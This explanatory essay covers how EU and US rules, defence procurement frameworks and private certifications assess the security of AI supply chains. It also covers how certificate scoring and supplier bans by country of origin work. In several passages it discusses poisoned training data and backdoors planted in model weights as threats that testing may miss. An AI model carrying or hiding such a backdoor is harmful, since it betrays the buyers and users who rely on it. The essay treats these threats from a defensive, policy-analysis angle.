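*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It copied the Cyber Resilience Act's link to the AI Act into the AI Act itself, as Article 42(3), to make the link easier to find. Its recitals state that the relationship between the two laws should not change.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the new paragraph applies. The paragraph will have little practical effect until the duties it refers to begin.

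| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | The CRA's rules on notified bodies |
| 11 September 2026 | The CRA's duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, such as employment |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the CRA, including the SBOM duty |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

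The new dates matter more to the link than the copied paragraph does, because they cut the gap between the start of duties for the listed uses and the start of the CRA's product requirements from 16 months to nine days. Under the original timetable, those duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, and a manufacturer would have had to show compliance with Article 15 before the CRA fully applied.

Under the Omnibus, two products with the same model and the same use could have different supervisors. If the base model's maker sold its own version of the dismissal tool, the European Commission's AI Office would enforce the AI Act against it. A national authority would be responsible for the company's version, because the company built it on another firm's model.

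### A US defence framework built on CMMC

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly US defence policy law, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering and theft, and it covers source code, model weights, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate a model's trustworthiness.

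Congress chose something close to a common base. The framework must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's publications and extend existing frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Extra protections against the most capable attackers should, where feasible, apply to all the Pentagon's software, with specific parts for highly capable AI. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must also add the framework to its procurement rules, so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI have to comply.

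CMMC is better suited to protecting model weights than to dealing with poisoned data. It checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their own computers. Much the same controls would protect model weights, which are also files that somebody might steal. The controls would not help if an attacker had poisoned a dataset before the contractor bought it.

CMMC is also changing. Its second phase would have required outside certification for many contractors from 10 November 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). In July the Pentagon suspended that phase and began a 60-day review, but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening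 the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, 2026). By late October the task force reviewing the program had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the AI framework. It required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The Pentagon might reasonably wait for the CMMC reforms, since AI requirements written for the old scheme might need rewriting. But contractors would have no settled AI requirements in the meantime.

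The same act gives a Pentagon team until June 2027 to write a separate framework for assessing AI models, covering performance, testing and security, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Congress added AI to the existing scheme for contractor security but gave a specialist team the job of deciding how to assess models. Assessing the contract assistant would require a similar division of labour.

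*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### Optional attestations, and an order about frontier models

Civilian agencies have moved away from a single software requirement. Until January 2026, federal agencies had to obtain the common self-attestation form from software producers before using certain products. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum, withdrew that rule. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set security policies that match their own risks. They may use the old form and write contracts entitling them to an SBOM on request.

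Vought argued that the old policy put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the result as requirements tailored to each agency. A supplier to five agencies could now face five sets of questions about the same software. This duplication is unrelated to AI, and merging software and AI frameworks would not remove it.

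The memorandum doesn't mention models or training data. An agency that wanted to buy the contract assistant could ask for an AIBOM, but the agency would have to decide what it should contain.

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not change these rules. It directs agencies to measure the cyber capabilities of advanced models and design a voluntary framework for their developers. Under that framework, developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order's section on the framework may not be used to create a mandatory licence. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

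This assessment measures whether someone could use a model to attack other systems, whereas the contract assistant's owner wants a supply chain check to find out whether someone tampered with the model. The order could therefore cover a powerful model with perfect provenance, and it would have little bearing on a weak model with a backdoor.

### What certificates examine, and who examines

Private certifications also differ in whether they add AI to existing assessments. HITRUST, a US certification organisation that began in health care, offers AI security certification as an addition to its ordinary assessment. The assessor who examines a company's accounts, servers and suppliers also checks the additional requirements for its AI system.

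ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, can be used on its own. Its auditors examine the organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, and check whether staff follow them. They might ask how the company records where its contract questions came from and look at some examples, but they don't have to test the adapter for a backdoor. The certificate therefore shows that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but is weaker evidence about any particular model.

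FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, also covers hosted models. It is well suited to assessing access, encryption and incident response, but gives less information about how the provider trained the model.

An assessor also needs the right skills. HITRUST approves the firms that carry out its assessments, while ISO auditors usually work for certification bodies that an accreditation body supervises. The EU has gone further and divided AI expertise by subject. Under the Omnibus, a body applying to assess AI must specify which types of system it wants to cover, and it may assess only the types it is approved for. For example, a body approved only for image analysis could not certify a text generator. Text processing, image and video processing, and generative AI have separate codes, and AI agents come under emerging technologies.

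Because specialists may be scarce at first, the EU is temporarily letting bodies already approved for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The arrangement lets one assessor handle the whole product, but that assessor may know medical devices well and have little experience in evaluating training data.

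### How much does duplication cost?

Officials complain about the burden of assessment more often than they measure it. Vought called the old attestation process "unproven and burdensome" without giving hours or dollars. The Omnibus attributes the AI Act's "heavier than expected" burden to late standards and late preparations for assessment, but that explanation gives no figure either. Estimates of audit hours and fees for private certificates mostly come from firms that sell audits, or software and advice for passing them. These estimates may help a company plan its budget, but they are poor evidence of how much time and money a second assessment adds.

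Counting overlapping requirements gives only a rough idea of how much work a second assessment would repeat. Of the 72 provisions in ETSI's AI standard, 42 would apply equally well to a program without a model. If an assessor had already checked the equivalent requirements for software, and every provision took the same time to check, 58% of a separate AI assessment would repeat earlier work.

But the provisions won't all take the same time. Confirming that a company has a policy for reporting flaws is quick, whereas judging its defences against poisoning is slow. If each ordinary provision takes one hour and each of the other 30 takes six, the AI assessment takes 222 hours, of which 42, or 19%, are repeated. The hours are invented, but the comparison shows why a large overlap in requirements may lead to a modest saving. It also suggests that a company can avoid much of the repeated work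 under separate frameworks if the second assessor accepts the first one's findings.

Small suppliers have the most to gain from a single assessment because much of the cost doesn't depend on the size of the business. A company with ten employees needs a written risk assessment just as one with ten thousand does. Singsit (2026), in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, reports that the suspension followed concerns about the burden on small contractors. This is evidence that even one outside assessment can be hard to afford, but it doesn't show how much a separate AI assessment would add, since CMMC did not yet have one.

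The EU is trying to reduce the paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies may document high-risk AI in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Omnibus extended this option to somewhat larger companies. It also requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and other EU product laws together. The simplified form makes documentation easier but doesn't reduce the cost of testing for poisoned data.

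### One certificate for parts that got different checks

Assessment for a single certificate may save time by giving the least attention to the parts hardest to examine. Suppose a scheme awarded one point for each of ETSI's 72 provisions and set a pass mark of 70%. A company that met all 42 ordinary provisions, earned half a point on each of the 24 adapted ones and ignored the six new ones would score 75%. It would pass without any of the standard's AI-specific human oversight and with only partial defences against poisoning, and a buyer who saw only the certificate could not detect these gaps.

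Separate certificates avoid this problem only if buyers ask for both. A supplier with an excellent software certificate and no AI certificate can advertise the first without mentioning that it lacks the second. A better remedy is to require a minimum standard for each kind of component and report the findings separately. The certificate for the contract assistant could confirm that an assessor had checked the packages and the build, list the backdoor tests on the adapter, and state that nobody had examined the base model's training data.

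The EU applies a similar principle. The AI Act recognises certificates from EU cybersecurity schemes, but only "in so far as" they cover its own requirements. The CRA's condition about the declaration has the same purpose. The rule is sound in theory, but its value depends on how carefully someone checks the declaration. For the dismissal tool, the company itself would do the checking.

Suppliers also take a legal risk when they promise more security than they deliver. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* describes a series of US settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms in government contracts without doing enough to comply. The law firm expects the same pattern for defence AI. Such cases give suppliers a reason to answer honestly, but an honest supplier can still be wrong when it declares that its model has no backdoor.

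### Excluding suppliers by origin

Some rules disqualify a component because of who made it, regardless of the evidence about its security. According to AI Law Wiki, the 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and names the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The ban also covers contractors, though the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation.

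The US has also excluded ordinary software by origin, including products from the Russian security company Kaspersky. Such rules are more tempting for models because a buyer can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor by testing. If the company suspected that a foreign government had influenced the maker of its base model, a clean scan would not show that the model was safe. Avoiding the maker might be cheaper than trying to prove that it was.

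The argument depends on how the company gets the model. With a hosted service, the provider receives the company's questions and can change the model at any time. A downloaded model can run on the company's own server without contacting its maker, and its weights stay the same until somebody replaces them. Running it this way removes two of the main worries about a foreign supplier, but the maker could still have planted something in the weights before publishing them.

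An origin rule also has to define when one model counts as descended from another. The definition would have to cover cases where an American company fine-tunes a Chinese model, merges 5% of its weights into another model, or trains a new model on its answers. Suppliers would need reliable lineage records to comply, but fewer than a third of the model pages on Hugging Face list a base model, so suppliers could easily break a ban by accident.

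An inventory therefore helps enforce an origin rule, but the decision about origin should stay separate from the security assessment. The rule might bar a Chinese model that passes every available test and allow an American one containing poisoned data that its maker never noticed.
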